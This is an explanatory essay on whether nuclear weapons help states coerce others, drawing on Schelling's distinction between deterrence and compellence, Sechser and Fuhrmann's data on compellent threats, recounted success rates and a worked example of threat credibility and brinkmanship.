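# Do nuclear weapons confer an outsized strategic advantage? The record on coercion, war and deterrence

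## Strategic advantage, deterrence and compellence

Nuclear weapons release energy by splitting or fusing atomic nuclei, and a single warhead can destroy a city. The United States dropped two on Japan in August 1945, and no state has used one in war since. Nine states have them today: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which has never officially confirmed its arsenal. Scholars and officials have disagreed for eighty years about what nuclear weapons do for a state in its dealings with others.

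One view is that nuclear weapons let their owner dictate terms. By President Truman's later account, James Byrnes, soon to be American secretary of state, told him in the spring of 1945 that the bomb might let the United States set its own terms at the end of the war. The present-day version is milder. *Nuclear Coercion in Myth and Reality*, the closing chapter of a book that argues against this view (Sechser and Fuhrmann, 2017), describes a growing belief that nuclear states deter attacks better than other states, win crises more easily and extract more concessions from their opponents.

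The rival answer is that the bomb mainly protects its owner. Bernard Brodie, a naval theorist at Yale, published an early statement of this view in 1946. He wrote that armed forces had so far existed chiefly to win wars, and that their chief purpose from now on must be to avert them (reprinted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Brodie and the Bomb*). Brodie did not think this protection was automatic. In the same work, he warned that a bomb that could be used without fear of retaliation in kind would encourage aggression, so the United States first had to make sure it could always retaliate (quoted on the nuclear policy blog Arms Control Wonk, 2012). He also expected the political crises that lead to wars to continue much as before.

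The answer matters for policy. Perkovich (2017), in *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, a review of Sechser and Fuhrmann's book, points out that the spread of nuclear weapons looks less dangerous if they add little to a state's power to coerce. But Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, note that a new nuclear state could use its arsenal to deter an opponent from using nuclear weapons and then feel freer to attack with conventional forces. The nuclear record also matters to people who expect advanced AI to give its first owner a comparable lead.

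### Four meanings of "advantage"

Much of the disagreement comes from treating "strategic advantage" as one thing. It covers at least four, and evidence for one of them may be no evidence for the others:

- Safety from attack: other states attack the owner, or its allies, less than they otherwise would.
- Success in making others yield: the owner threatens a state and gets what it wants without having to fight for it.
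- Success in war: the owner wins the wars it does fight.
- General influence: other states defer to the owner even when it has not threatened them.

The 1991 Gulf War shows the difference between a successful threat and a successful war. Iraq had occupied Kuwait, and a US-led coalition demanded that it leave or face attack. Iraq stayed, and the coalition drove it out. In *Standoffs*, another chapter of their book, Sechser and Fuhrmann object that many studies of coercive diplomacy count this case as an American victory, although the threat failed and only the war succeeded. A data set that doesn't separate the two will overstate how well threats work.

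Safety and influence are harder to observe than victory or surrender. A state may go unattacked because others fear retaliation or because no one wants to attack it. Influence is even harder to observe, since there may be no recorded demand or refusal. Henry Kissinger claimed in 1956 that the Soviet Union no longer needed to make overt threats because every government would take the Soviet nuclear stockpile into account anyway. He may have been right, but it is difficult to say what evidence would have disproved his claim.

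### Coercion and brute force

Most of the vocabulary in this field comes from the economist Thomas Schelling and his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. Its opening chapter, "The Diplomacy of Violence", distinguishes brute force, which is taking something, from coercion, which is making someone hand it over. Brute force has to overcome the enemy's strength, while coercion influences the enemy's choices by threatening harm that the enemy can avoid by giving way.

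Suppose that two states, A and B, both want the same border valley. There are four ways A might go about it.

A may already hold the valley. It stations troops there and announces that it will fight if B's army crosses the river. This is deterrence, coercion meant to stop B from doing something it has not yet done. B complies by staying where it is.

If B holds the valley, A may threaten to bombard B unless it withdraws by the end of the month. Schelling coined the word "compellence" for this kind of coercion, in which a state can comply only by acting, either to change what it is doing or to give something up.

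Or A may seize the valley by driving out B's garrison, regardless of what B wants. This is brute force, and it depends on A having the stronger forces there.

Finally, A may bomb, which can be brute force or compellence depending on the purpose. If A bombs the garrison until it can no longer fight, that is brute force again. If A bombs B's cities so that B's government will order the garrison home, it is compellence with the punishment already under way. Schelling thought the same violence could be both at once, at different levels of command. The German raids on London in 1940 were meant to terrify Londoners, but to Churchill, who was not going to give in over a few casualties, they mattered because they made the city less efficient. Schelling saw the atomic bombs of 1945 as almost pure coercion, because their political target was the government in Tokyo, not the factories of Hiroshima.

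Coercion therefore requires a kind of bargain. B must believe that it will be harmed if it refuses and spared if it complies, and it must prefer losing the valley to suffering that harm. If B expects to be bombarded either way, it has no reason to leave. A coercive threat works best when it never has to be carried out, whereas brute force achieves nothing until it is used.

Schelling's term "coercion" includes deterrence, but some later writers use the word for compellence alone. Sechser and Fuhrmann use it in this narrow sense when they conclude, in *Nuclear Coercion and Nuclear Skepticism*, that nuclear weapons are useful for deterrence but not for coercion.

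### When the two sides disagree about the status quo

The line between deterrence and compellence depends on what the status quo is, and the parties often disagree about that. In the 1950s the United States threatened China to protect Taiwan, which Americans saw as deterrence. The political scientists Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein objected that for Beijing the same threats were compellent, because they forced China to accept the division of its country. They argued similarly that when the United States shielded Panama's revolt from Colombian troops in 1903, it forced Colombia to accept the loss of a province.

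Counting threats requires a rule for such cases. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011), which introduced the main data set on the subject, considers only material facts. A threat is compellent if the target would have to change something on the ground to comply, and deterrent if it could comply by doing nothing. In 1950 Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, warned the United States not to cross the 38th parallel into North Korea. Some scholars call this warning compellent because Washington had already approved the crossing, but Sechser leaves it out because American troops had not yet entered. He also leaves out the "War of Flags" of 1996, in which Greece and Turkey took turns planting a flag on a disputed islet in the Aegean and warning the other to drop its claim. Each side issued its warning after seizing the islet, so the other could comply by doing nothing.

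Sechser presents this as a way to keep the coding consistent and says it implies no judgment about who rightfully owns what. But it means that a list of compellent threats will omit cases in which a state seizes territory by surprise and then threatens anyone who tries to take it back. If nuclear weapons help states keep territory they have seized, that benefit will be counted as deterrence.

Schelling thought that the distinction between deterrence and compellence could disappear once fighting had begun, and that a threat to make someone stop what they were already doing was much like compellence. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States moved from deterrence to compellence. It had warned the Soviet Union against placing offensive weapons in Cuba, and when the warning failed, President Kennedy had to get the missiles removed.

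### Why Schelling thought compellence was harder

Several differences between the two kinds of threat favour the deterrer. In *The Art of Commitment*, the second chapter of his book, Schelling begins with who has to move first. If I park my car across your road, you decide whether to collide. If you want to make me move, you have to drive at me so fast that you can no longer stop and only I can prevent the crash, which is much more complicated to arrange. A deterrer can set up the danger and wait, but a compeller usually has to start doing something and keep doing it until the other side gives in, so it has to choose an action it can endure itself.

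A state with very destructive weapons can deter by threatening a response out of all proportion to what it is protecting, because if the threat works, the response never comes. Schelling thought that threatening to throw a large bomb unless someone moves was much weaker, because the target will not believe the threat until the bomb is in the air, when it is too late to prevent the damage.

Compellent threats also raise a problem of timing. A deterrent threat such as "don't cross this line" can stand indefinitely, but a demand to "leave" raises the question of when. The target cannot comply if it has too little time, and has no need to act if it has too much. Schelling concluded that a compellent threat must have a deadline. Sechser disagrees, at least about the definition. He reports that leaders rarely set explicit deadlines because they like to keep their options open, and he prefers to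 test whether deadlines help rather than assume that they do.

Compellent demands are also less clear than deterrent ones, since "stop where you are" is unambiguous but "go back" leaves open how far. The target also has to worry about further demands. A deterrer proves every day that it will not shoot those who stay on their side of the line, but a compeller who says "move back a mile and I won't attack" cannot easily prove that it will not ask for a second mile next year. The political scientist Barry Posen later made this worry central to his own explanation, arguing that giving in to a compellent threat invites further predation in a way that respecting a deterrent one does not.

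The last difficulty is that compliance is visible. The Chinese government never had to admit that American threats kept it from taking Quemoy, a small Nationalist-held island off its coast, and it could keep saying that it would take the island later. But the Soviet government could hardly claim that it had been about to remove its missiles from Cuba anyway. Robert Art, another political scientist, has stressed this humiliation, and others have cited the psychological finding that people fight harder to avoid a loss than to make an equal gain. A challenger can reduce the embarrassment by keeping its demand private or vague, and Schelling considered whether this was why President Johnson said so little in public about what he wanted from North Vietnam in 1965. However, a vague demand is also harder to obey.

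Compellence can still work. In Schelling's view, the blockade of Cuba succeeded partly because it had some of the merits of deterrence. Once the American ships were in place, they could wait, and the Soviet government had to decide whether to run into them. But a more terrible weapon might not help much, because it makes refusing more dangerous without making the target any surer about the next demand or any less humiliated if it gives way.

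### Monopoly, superiority and second strike

Schelling argued that nuclear weapons changed the order of events in war. In earlier wars, an army generally had to win before it could do what it liked to the enemy's people, and the loser could not do the same in return. He did not think mass killing itself was new, and remarked that an ice pick would do against defenceless people. But a state with nuclear weapons can inflict that harm within hours, without winning first and even while losing. It therefore matters a great deal which side has them and whether they would survive an attack.

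A state has a nuclear monopoly in a dispute when it has nuclear weapons and its opponent has none. The United States had a monopoly against the whole world from 1945 to 1949, and any nuclear state today has one in a dispute with a non-nuclear state. Nuclear superiority means having a larger arsenal than the opponent, which is how Kroenig (2013), a political scientist who thinks it matters, uses the term.

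A large arsenal can still be vulnerable to a surprise attack. Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. Schelling illustrated its importance with two gunfighters in a Western town. Each can kill the other, but only the slower one dies. If a surprise attack could destroy the other side's bombs on the ground, both sides would have a reason to strike first. If each side would still have enough bombs after an attack to destroy the attacker's society, neither can gain by striking first. Strategists call this condition mutually assured destruction. Churchill used similar reasoning before nuclear weapons existed, when he told the House of Commons in 1934 that two powers equally able to devastate each other from the air would probably both refrain.

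Under mutually assured destruction, a state may have far more warheads than its rival and still be unable to protect itself. Whether the extra warheads give it any advantage at that point is disputed. Kroenig weighs superiority against the balance of resolve, meaning which side is willing to run the greater risk of nuclear war. Schelling's account of the Hungarian uprising of 1956 suggests that deterrence, at least, does not require superiority. He wrote that the West stayed out because the Soviet Union could do serious damage and seemed likely to react, though the West did not believe that the Soviet Union was stronger or that a war would hurt the West more.

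### Coercionists and skeptics

Sechser and Fuhrmann named the two camps in the current debate. Nuclear coercionists hold that nuclear weapons help states compel others, while nuclear skeptics, including Sechser and Fuhrmann, hold that they mostly do not. The skeptics agree that the weapons are good for defending their owner, so the dispute is mainly about compellence.

*Standoffs* distinguishes two versions of the coercionist position. In the absolutist version, threats from nuclear states succeed more often than threats from other states, whoever the target is. In the relativist version, they succeed more often only when the challenger has a nuclear advantage over the target, most obviously a monopoly. Coercionists also tend to expect nuclear states to push harder in a crisis, because they think war would do their opponents more harm. Skeptics expect nuclear states neither to succeed more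 often nor to push harder, mainly because they doubt that targets believe a refusal would lead to a nuclear attack.

The camps also differ over what counts as a nuclear threat. Coercionists generally follow Paul Nitze, an American official who wrote in 1956 that the existence of atomic weapons would affect all future wars. On that view, any demand by a nuclear state carries an implied nuclear threat, whether or not anyone mentions the bomb. Sechser and Fuhrmann answer that leaders bring nuclear weapons into a crisis only by taking some action, such as alerting nuclear forces or making a verbal threat. Their statistics still include every compellent threat by a nuclear state, because a fair test of Nitze's claim requires it. Downes and Glaser accept that reasoning, but point out that both camps' figures therefore measure the effect of owning nuclear weapons, not the effect of threatening to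 use them.

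## How often threats by nuclear-armed states succeed

Coercionists claim that threats from nuclear states succeed more often than threats from non-nuclear states. Testing this requires a list of successful and failed threats by both kinds of state, to compare their success rates. Sechser built the Militarized Compellent Threats (MCT) data, which cover 1918 to 2001, for tests of this kind.

### What counts as a threat and as a success

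Sechser gathered candidate cases from existing databases of crises and military disputes, other scholars' case studies and encyclopedic histories of conflict. Besides his rule about material change, he required an explicit demand and a threat of force, which the challenger could state or make by publicly moving troops when it issued the demand. He excluded threats against non-state actors such as rebels and terrorist groups. He also excluded threats with only an implied demand, because the target's misunderstanding alone might make them fail. But he kept threats that look insincere in hindsight, such as bluffs and ultimatums meant to provoke a refusal, since the target could not be sure at the time that they were insincere.

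Sechser also leaves out threats between states already at war, because he expects threats to work differently once fighting has begun. The MCT data are therefore evidence only about peacetime disputes. This exclusion matters more for nuclear weapons, because it removes the American demand for Japan's surrender in 1945, which Downes and Glaser consider one of only three plausible successes of nuclear compellence. It also removes any threats the United States made to end the Korean War.

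The final list has 210 episodes. Each has one target, but in 24 of them several states made the threat together, and pairing every challenger with its target gives 242 dyads. Each threat of force against a target counts as one episode, however many demands it backs. Japan's long list of demands on China in 1936 is one episode because a single threat backed them all. Britain and France made a new threat each time they pressed Germany for reparations after the First World War, so those crises count as several episodes. A threat against two targets counts as two, so the Soviet demand that Britain and France leave Suez in 1956 appears twice.

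Sechser recorded whether each target complied fully, partly or not at all, and separately whether the challenger then took what it wanted by force. The success rate depends on which of these outcomes count as success. In his own article, Sechser used full compliance, and 87 of the 210 threats (41.4 percent) met that standard. The book he later wrote with Fuhrmann counts a threat as successful only if the target voluntarily meets every demand and the challenger does not have to use force (Sechser and Fuhrmann 2017, *Appendix*). Under this stricter rule, the overall rate is about 30 percent.

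The choice changes whether particular cases count as successes. In 1968 the Soviet Union demanded that Czechoslovakia reverse its political reforms, then invaded, and Czechoslovakia gave the reforms up. Sechser's article lists this as a success, but the book lists it as a failure.

### The success rates

In *Standoffs*, Sechser and Fuhrmann report that nuclear challengers succeeded in 20 percent of their threats and non-nuclear challengers in 32 percent, a gap that is statistically significant at the 90 percent level, a lenient standard. When the challenger had nuclear weapons and the target did not, 16 percent of threats succeeded, compared with 33 percent of all other threats. That gap is significant at the 95 percent level.

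Perkovich describes 33 percent as the success rate for states without nuclear weapons, but that figure also includes the few threats in which both sides had them. Challengers did fairly well in those cases, succeeding in three of the seven on the chapter's lists. Seven cases are too few to support a conclusion, but the relativist version of the coercionist position predicts the opposite pattern.

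Raw success rates can mislead because nuclear states differ from other states in more than their weapons. Sechser and Fuhrmann therefore used regressions to estimate how much nuclear status changes the probability of success when other factors stay the same. These included the balance of conventional power, the history of conflict between the two states, whether the demand concerned territory or leadership, and whether the challenger made a show of force. The predicted probability of success falls from 41 percent for a non-nuclear challenger to 29 percent for a nuclear one. Against non-nuclear targets, it falls from 40 to 24 percent. The 12-point drop in the main comparison isn't statistically significant, so it could plausibly be due to chance.

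Having or not having the bomb is a crude measure, so they also tried the number of warheads, which side had more, and the ratio and difference between the two arsenals. None of these was related to whether threats succeeded.

They then loosened the definition of success. One version allowed the challenger to use limited force, provided that the target suffered fewer than 100 deaths. The other also accepted compliance with any one of the demands. They found no nuclear advantage under either version. The first version turns two failures by nuclear states into successes, the invasion of Czechoslovakia and a 1969 Soviet demand that China negotiate over their border. This would raise the nuclear success rate from 20 to about 24 percent. A loose rule is risky, though, because it can count the military occupation of a country as a successful threat. They also repeated the analysis with only the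 threats made after 1945 and found similar results.

### Ten successes in seven crises

Because *Standoffs* lists every threat by a nuclear state, a reader can check what these percentages consist of. The ten successes come from seven crises:

- In 1956 the Soviet Union demanded that Britain and France withdraw from the Suez Canal, and hinted at rocket attacks. Both withdrew, which gives two successes, although the United States was pressing them to leave at the same time.
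- In 1961, after the assassination of the dictator Rafael Trujillo, the United States demanded that the Dominican Republic permit elections.
- In 1962 the United States demanded that the Soviet Union remove its missiles from Cuba. Attorney General Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, made the most explicit threat in a meeting with the Soviet ambassador.
- In 1970 the United States demanded that the Soviet Union stop building a submarine base in Cuba.
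- In 1994 the United States, Britain and France demanded that the Bosnian Serbs withdraw their heavy artillery from Sarajevo, and threatened air strikes. This gives three successes.
- Also in 1994, the United States demanded that Haiti's military rulers restore the elected president, Jean-Bertrand Aristide. They agreed when an invasion force was already on its way.
- In 1997 the United States demanded that Iraq readmit weapons inspectors.

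Sechser and Fuhrmann find an implied threat of nuclear attack only at Suez and in the Cuban missile crisis, and they consider its effect ambiguous in both. They find no nuclear threat of any kind in the other five crises. Perkovich thinks that cases such as Haiti and the Dominican Republic might make a reader laugh at statistical analysis. His objection is fair, since Haiti's leaders were not weighing the risk of a nuclear strike. But including these cases works against the skeptics' conclusion, because each one raises the success rate of nuclear states.

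### Forty-one failures

Three of the best-known failures are American attempts to free captives. North Korea seized the intelligence ship USS Pueblo in 1968, held its crew for eleven months and never returned the ship. Cambodia seized the merchant ship Mayaguez in 1975 and freed the crew on the morning that American marines landed on a nearby island to rescue them. *Standoffs* lists the threat as a failure. Iran held the staff of the American embassy in Tehran from 1979 to 1981. Sechser does not count their release as compliance, because the American threat to use force had faded by then. Sechser and Fuhrmann stress that in all three cases the captives mattered much more to the United States than to the states holding them, and that those states would have lost little by releasing them.

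The failures include the 1990 demand that Iraq leave Kuwait, which appears twice, once for the United States and once for Britain. They also include Britain's 1982 demand that Argentina leave the Falkland Islands, China's 1979 demand that Vietnam end its occupation of Cambodia, and the American and British demands in 2001 that Afghanistan hand over al Qaeda's leaders.

Some pairs of cases are hard to reconcile with the idea that the nuclear balance decides outcomes. Iraq gave in to the American demand to readmit inspectors in 1997 but refused the same demand in 1998, though its nuclear disadvantage had not changed. In 1956 nuclear-armed Britain failed to make Egypt reopen the Suez Canal, and within weeks it gave in to the Soviet Union.

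Very few of the 41 failures tested a nuclear threat. Sechser and Fuhrmann identify significant nuclear brinkmanship in only two of the crises, the Soviet-Chinese border conflict of 1969 and the confrontation between India and Pakistan in 2001 and 2002. Whether the first was a failure is disputed. Another chapter of their book classifies Soviet nuclear coercion of China as apparently successful, and Downes and Glaser count one of two Soviet nuclear threats in that crisis as a success. The 1969 crisis is therefore one of the better pieces of evidence for the coercionists, even though it is listed as a failure.

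### Recounting the cases

The published figures rest on so few cases that small decisions about counting could matter. The text of *Standoffs* gives 49 threats by nuclear challengers, its lists of successes and failures add up to 51, and Downes and Glaser count 50. The success rate is about 20 percent on all three counts. But in a simple test based on the published percentages, the difference in success rates between nuclear and non-nuclear challengers is significant at the 90 percent level with 51 cases and falls just short with 49.

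A second problem is that a joint threat is counted once for each state that made it. Perkovich points out that the Sarajevo success appears three times. But failures are also repeated. The United States, Britain and France made failed joint threats against the Bosnian Serbs in 1993 and Serbia in 1998, and the United States and Britain made three more. If each joint threat counts once, eight of 42 threats succeeded, or 19 percent. Sechser and Fuhrmann made a similar check by keeping only the main challenger in each case, and their findings hardly changed.

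South Africa is a more serious problem. Six of the failures were its demands, in 1981 and 1985, that neighbouring states stop supporting the African National Congress, the movement fighting apartheid. The South African government built its nuclear weapons in secret and admitted to them only in 1993, after dismantling them. Neighbours may have suspected that the weapons existed, but threats from a government that denies having nuclear weapons are a poor test of whether such weapons intimidate other states. Without these six threats, the success rate rises to 22 percent.

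The same argument is weaker for Israel, which has five failures on the list and an unconfirmed arsenal, because other governments have long assumed that the weapons exist. Timing also matters, since the earliest of the five threats dates from 1967, when Israel had at most a rudimentary capability. Sechser notes that scholars disagree slightly about when Israel, India and Pakistan acquired nuclear weapons, but he got nearly identical results with a second set of dates. Leaving out both Israel and South Africa raises the success rate to 25 percent, though removing their eleven threats could only raise it, because all of them failed.

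The table below applies these changes to the chapter's lists one at a time. The last column gives a 95 percent confidence interval, a range of underlying success rates reasonably compatible with the observed number of successes.

| How the threats are counted | Successes | Threats | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total in the chapter's text | 10 | 49 | 20% | 11–34% |
| Total in the chapter's lists | 10 | 51 | 20% | 11–32% |
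| Lists, each joint threat once | 8 | 42 | 19% | 10–33% |
| Lists, without South Africa | 10 | 45 | 22% | 13–36% |
| Lists, without South Africa and Israel | 10 | 40 | 25% | 14–40% |

In all of these counts, the nuclear rate is below the 32 percent that Sechser and Fuhrmann report for non-nuclear challengers. But every interval reaches 32 percent, so the nuclear rate alone does not show that nuclear states do worse. The intervals are also too narrow, because the calculation assumes that the threats are independent. Five of South Africa's six threats came in the same year and concerned the same issue, and Iraq refused much the same set of countries several times.

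### Did threats stop working for everyone after 1945?

Every threat by a nuclear state dates from after the Second World War, but the non-nuclear threats in the comparison go back to 1918. The five years with the most threats in the MCT data are 1935 to 1939, and the most frequent challenger is Japan, with 28 dyads, largely from its threats against China, the Soviet Union and Mongolia in the 1930s. If threats worked better in that period for reasons unrelated to nuclear weapons, the comparison would make nuclear states look less effective at coercion than they are.

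In his doctoral dissertation, *Compellence*, Dziubinski (2004) found evidence that the success rate of compellence dropped rapidly after 1945 and stayed low, although states kept attempting it about as often as before. The possible causes he identifies include the American policy of containment, the spread of norms against this kind of pressure, and a shift in compellence from the centre of the international system to its edges.

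Dziubinski's finding is weaker because he used a large database of militarized disputes. *Standoffs* cites an analysis that found threats in barely a tenth of those disputes, and many of the rest were minor incidents such as border clashes. Dziubinski recoded the outcomes, but his rates are still not directly comparable with those from the MCT data.

Sechser and Fuhrmann's check with post-1945 threats addresses part of this problem. It shows that including the interwar years does not mask a nuclear advantage. But some of the 12-point gap in the raw rates probably reflects the period, so the gap might be smaller if nuclear states were compared only with their contemporaries.

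### Shows of force and disputed territory

In *Standoffs*, nuclear challengers mobilised troops or made some other show of force in a crisis 78 percent of the time and non-nuclear challengers 74 percent. The difference is not statistically significant, although coercionists expect nuclear states to push harder. The rate was 75 percent both with and without a nuclear monopoly. Sechser and Fuhrmann still found no relationship after controlling for the stakes, conventional power, distance and other factors, using the same variables as a study that had supported the coercionist view.

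This is decent evidence that nuclear states aren't generally bolder once they have made a threat. It is weaker evidence about nuclear risk-taking, because the measure doesn't distinguish an ordinary troop mobilisation from a nuclear alert. About three-quarters of all challengers made some show of force, which also limits how far nuclear states could exceed the average. Shows of force do seem to matter for the outcome. In Sechser's article, threats with a show of force achieved full compliance 50 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for threats without one.

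Another objection is that nuclear weapons might work without any explicit threat, as Kissinger claimed of the Soviet stockpile. The MCT data cannot test this because they include only cases with a threat. Sechser and Fuhrmann therefore turned to a second data set of 348 territorial disputes between 1919 and 1995, many of which involved no explicit coercive demand. According to Perkovich's summary of the results, nuclear-armed states won concessions in territorial negotiations at a rate of 35 percent, compared with 36 percent for non-nuclear states. Nuclear states did not do much better by fighting over territory. Of their 23 military confrontations in seven disputes between 1945 and 1995, 70 percent brought no major territorial gain.

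The near-identical negotiation rates make it harder to argue that nuclear weapons confer an unrecorded advantage, at least in disputes over land. They don't show whether governments defer to nuclear states on matters such as trade, alliances or votes at the United Nations.

### "Less successful" or "no more successful"?

Perkovich, citing these results, writes that nuclear-armed states were less successful at coercion than states without nuclear weapons. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, the article that preceded the book, claim only that threats from nuclear states are "no more likely to succeed".

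The best evidence for the stronger wording comes from cases of nuclear monopoly. Sechser's original article counts episodes and uses the looser standard of full compliance. In it, challengers with a nuclear advantage succeeded in six of 33 cases (18.2 percent) and all others in 81 of 177 (45.8 percent), a gap very unlikely to arise by chance. The corresponding rates in the book are 16 and 33 percent, and the difference is also statistically significant. Leaving out South Africa and Israel raises the rate under monopoly to seven in 33, or 21 percent, which narrows the book's gap somewhat.

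These comparisons don't control for other differences between states, though, and nuclear states are usually strong in other ways. Sechser found that challengers that spent more on their armed forces than the target succeeded in 36.2 percent of cases, compared with 59.6 percent for challengers that spent less. Strong states in general seem to have trouble with compellent threats, so a low success rate for nuclear states may have little to do with their nuclear weapons.

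Kroenig thinks a data set in which conventionally stronger states do not get their way more often must be flawed. Sechser and Fuhrmann replied in *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority, Part III*, on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, that leaders of weak states have good reasons to resist powerful challengers, such as building a reputation or gaining support at home. They also pointed out that the data do show that signals of resolve matter, and that other researchers have used the data to find effects of alliances, trade and geography. This is a reasonable defence, since pure noise would not produce such patterns. But their argument about weak states also suggests that these states resist strong challengers whether or not the challenger has nuclear weapons, which is a reason not to blame the weapons for the low success rate.

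The regressions are the best available attempt to separate the two, and in them the nuclear penalty is not statistically significant. The penalty may still be real, because with about 50 threats by nuclear-armed states and ten successes, a study could easily miss an effect of several percentage points in either direction. Nuclear-armed states' threats did succeed less often, but the evidence does not show that nuclear weapons made them less effective.

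Nuclear challengers are better described as "no more successful" than non-nuclear challengers. On the raw figures for all nuclear challengers, a 95 percent interval for the difference in success rates runs from about 25 points worse than non-nuclear challengers to one or two points better. If nuclear weapons greatly improved the odds that a typical threat would work, the record should look quite different, unless nuclear states tend to make threats in cases that are harder to win.

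## Why nuclear threats are hard to believe

A weapon that can destroy a city ought to make a threat more frightening, so the poor record of nuclear-armed challengers needs explaining. Sechser and Fuhrmann explain it by credibility, the degree to which the target believes that the challenger would carry out its threat. Their argument, which they call nuclear skepticism theory, has four premises:

- A compellent threat tends to work when the challenger can seize the disputed thing, or can punish the target at little cost to itself.
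- Nuclear weapons cannot seize anything.
- Nuclear punishment would cost the challenger a great deal, even if the target could not retaliate in kind.
- Challengers seldom have their survival at stake, so what they demand is rarely worth that cost.

If all four hold, a target can refuse a nuclear state's demand without much fear of a nuclear attack, and only that state's conventional forces give it a reason to yield.

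According to *Standoffs*, compellent demands often concern territory, hostages or an occupied people, and a nuclear strike might destroy what the challenger wants. Nuclear weapons would not have helped the United States find Osama bin Laden in Afghanistan in 2001. The paper describes the costs of a nuclear strike as largely political and economic: sanctions, isolation, and other states building their own nuclear weapons or joining forces against the attacker. It also finds that neither the challenger's survival nor its government's depended on the outcome in any of the 41 failed threats.

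### A worked example

The border valley from the first section shows how these premises fit together. B holds the valley and A demands it. Suppose it is worth 10 to A and 20 to B, because B would be losing something it already has. The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

Suppose A threatens to invade a valley that is worth 10 to A and 20 to B. A's army has an 80 percent chance of taking it, and the war would do 5 units of damage to A and 10 to B. If B refuses to hand the valley over, A can expect to gain 0.8 × 10 − 5 = 3 by attacking and 0 by backing down, so B should believe the threat. B can expect 0.2 × 20 − 10 = −6 from fighting and 0 from handing the valley over, so it gives way.

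A might instead threaten to destroy one of B's cities. B would lose 200, and A would lose 60 through sanctions, lost allies and newly hostile neighbours. Even if B then handed over the valley, A would end up with 10 − 60 = −50. B can work out that A would do better to drop the matter, so this threat fails, whereas the ordinary threat, though less terrible, succeeds.

If B's army were instead using the valley to march on A's capital, forcing B out would be worth 100 to A rather than 10. Carrying out the nuclear threat would then gain A 100 − 60 = 40, so B would have good reason to believe it.

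| What A threatens | Value of the valley to A | Chance of getting it | Cost to A | A's expected gain from carrying out the threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invasion | 10 | 80% | 5 | 3 |
| Nuclear strike | 10 | 100% | 60 | −50 |
| Invasion, survival at stake | 100 | 80% | 5 | 75 |
| Nuclear strike, survival at stake | 100 | 100% | 60 | 40 |

But the higher stakes also make the invasion more attractive, and A would still rather use its army. The nuclear strike becomes the better choice only if the army's chance of success falls below 45 percent. A smaller backlash would also make the strike more attractive. Even at the original stakes, A would gain from the strike if the harm from the backlash were below 10.

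Sechser and Fuhrmann named much the same conditions in *Roundtable XI-15* (Trager, Beardsley and colleagues 2020), a discussion of their book. They think nuclear blackmail might work if the challenger has weak conventional forces, if its most important national interests are at stake, or if leaders no longer expect a serious international backlash.

### Objections to the premises

The political scientist Dan Reiter, who took part in that discussion, agreed that nuclear coercion is usually unlikely to work. But he thought the book wavered between saying it never works and saying it rarely does, and he argued for "rarely". He compared the bomb to a fire axe under glass in an office building, which is useless on most days but is still a tool.

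Nuclear weapons cannot seize territory by themselves, but like artillery, they can destroy the troops defending it so that an army can move in. Sechser and Fuhrmann accept this but argue that strong states don't need nuclear weapons to do it. In 1956, Britain might have been able to destroy Egyptian formations near the Suez Canal with nuclear weapons, but its conventional forces were adequate. This argument is convincing for Britain or the United States but weak for a state whose army is losing. Sechser and Fuhrmann concede this when they say that a nuclear threat from Pakistan might be more credible than one from the United States, because Pakistan has fewer alternatives.

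International backlash against a nuclear attack would matter to the challenger only as much as its government cared about it. Reiter points out that huge protests in Europe did little to sway President George W. Bush before the invasion of Iraq. He also expects a milder reaction if the challenger is reversing someone else's aggression, and suggests that a successful threat could reassure allies who might otherwise build their own bombs. Iraq is weak evidence, because a conventional invasion breaks no rule as old or as widely respected as the one against using nuclear weapons. Britain and France faced an international uproar over Suez even though they used only conventional force. No state has launched a nuclear attack since 1945, so Sechser and Fuhrmann, like their critics, have to guess how strong the reaction would be. The prospect of backlash would presumably deter an isolated state under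 heavy sanctions less than one with many allies and trading partners.

The premise about low stakes fails for a challenger that is losing a vital war. Sechser and Fuhrmann themselves give the example of an Indian army that has overrun Pakistan's defences and is marching on Islamabad. They think India would have to take a Pakistani threat against New Delhi seriously, and that Indian leaders know this. During the war in Ukraine, American intelligence agencies at one point put the chance of Russian nuclear use as high as 50 percent if Russia's lines in the south of the country collapsed, according to *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025).

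Skeptics can reply that these are cases of self-defence, where they always thought nuclear threats were credible. But a demand that an invading army go home is compellent, since the invader must move to comply. Reiter thinks nuclear coercion is most promising when it is used to demand a return to the status quo, because the challenger is then trying to undo a loss. He cites the American demand in the Cuban missile crisis, and imagines similar demands after a North Korean attack on South Korea. None of the 41 failures involved a challenger fighting for survival, so they don't show whether nuclear threats work in that situation.

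### The threat that leaves something to chance

Kroenig's more basic objection to the argument from credibility was that nuclear deterrence theory "does not stop with credibility problems; it begins there." Schelling had started from the problem that if both sides can destroy each other, neither can believably threaten to start a nuclear war on purpose. But a leader can take steps that raise the risk of an unplanned war, and can keep raising it until the other side gives in. Schelling called this "the threat that leaves something to chance", and it is the main idea behind nuclear brinkmanship.

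He illustrated it with two mountaineers tied together near the edge of a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to push the other off, because both would fall. But one of them can move closer to the edge, or stand on one foot, and leave the other to decide whether the dispute is worth the growing chance of an accident. In a crisis, a state can do something similar by putting its nuclear forces on alert or moving missiles forward.

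The worked example shows why this might succeed. If B refuses A's demand, it keeps a valley worth 20 unless A carries out the nuclear attack, in which case it loses the valley and suffers 200 in damage. Refusing is the better choice only while 20 × (1 − p) is greater than 200 × p, where p is the chance of attack, so B should give way once p exceeds about 9 percent. For the invasion, the threshold is about 77 percent. A nuclear threat can therefore work even on a target that thinks the threat is probably empty, which is the best argument the coercionists have. But A faces the danger too, so the outcome depends on which side will tolerate more of it.

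The Cuban missile crisis shows that such dangers can be real, because several events were outside the control of American and Soviet leaders. According to an account published by H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for scholars of diplomacy and security, an American pilot flew into Soviet airspace by mistake, and American radar stations falsely detected Soviet missile launches. Soviet crews in Cuba also shot down an American spy plane against instructions from Moscow.

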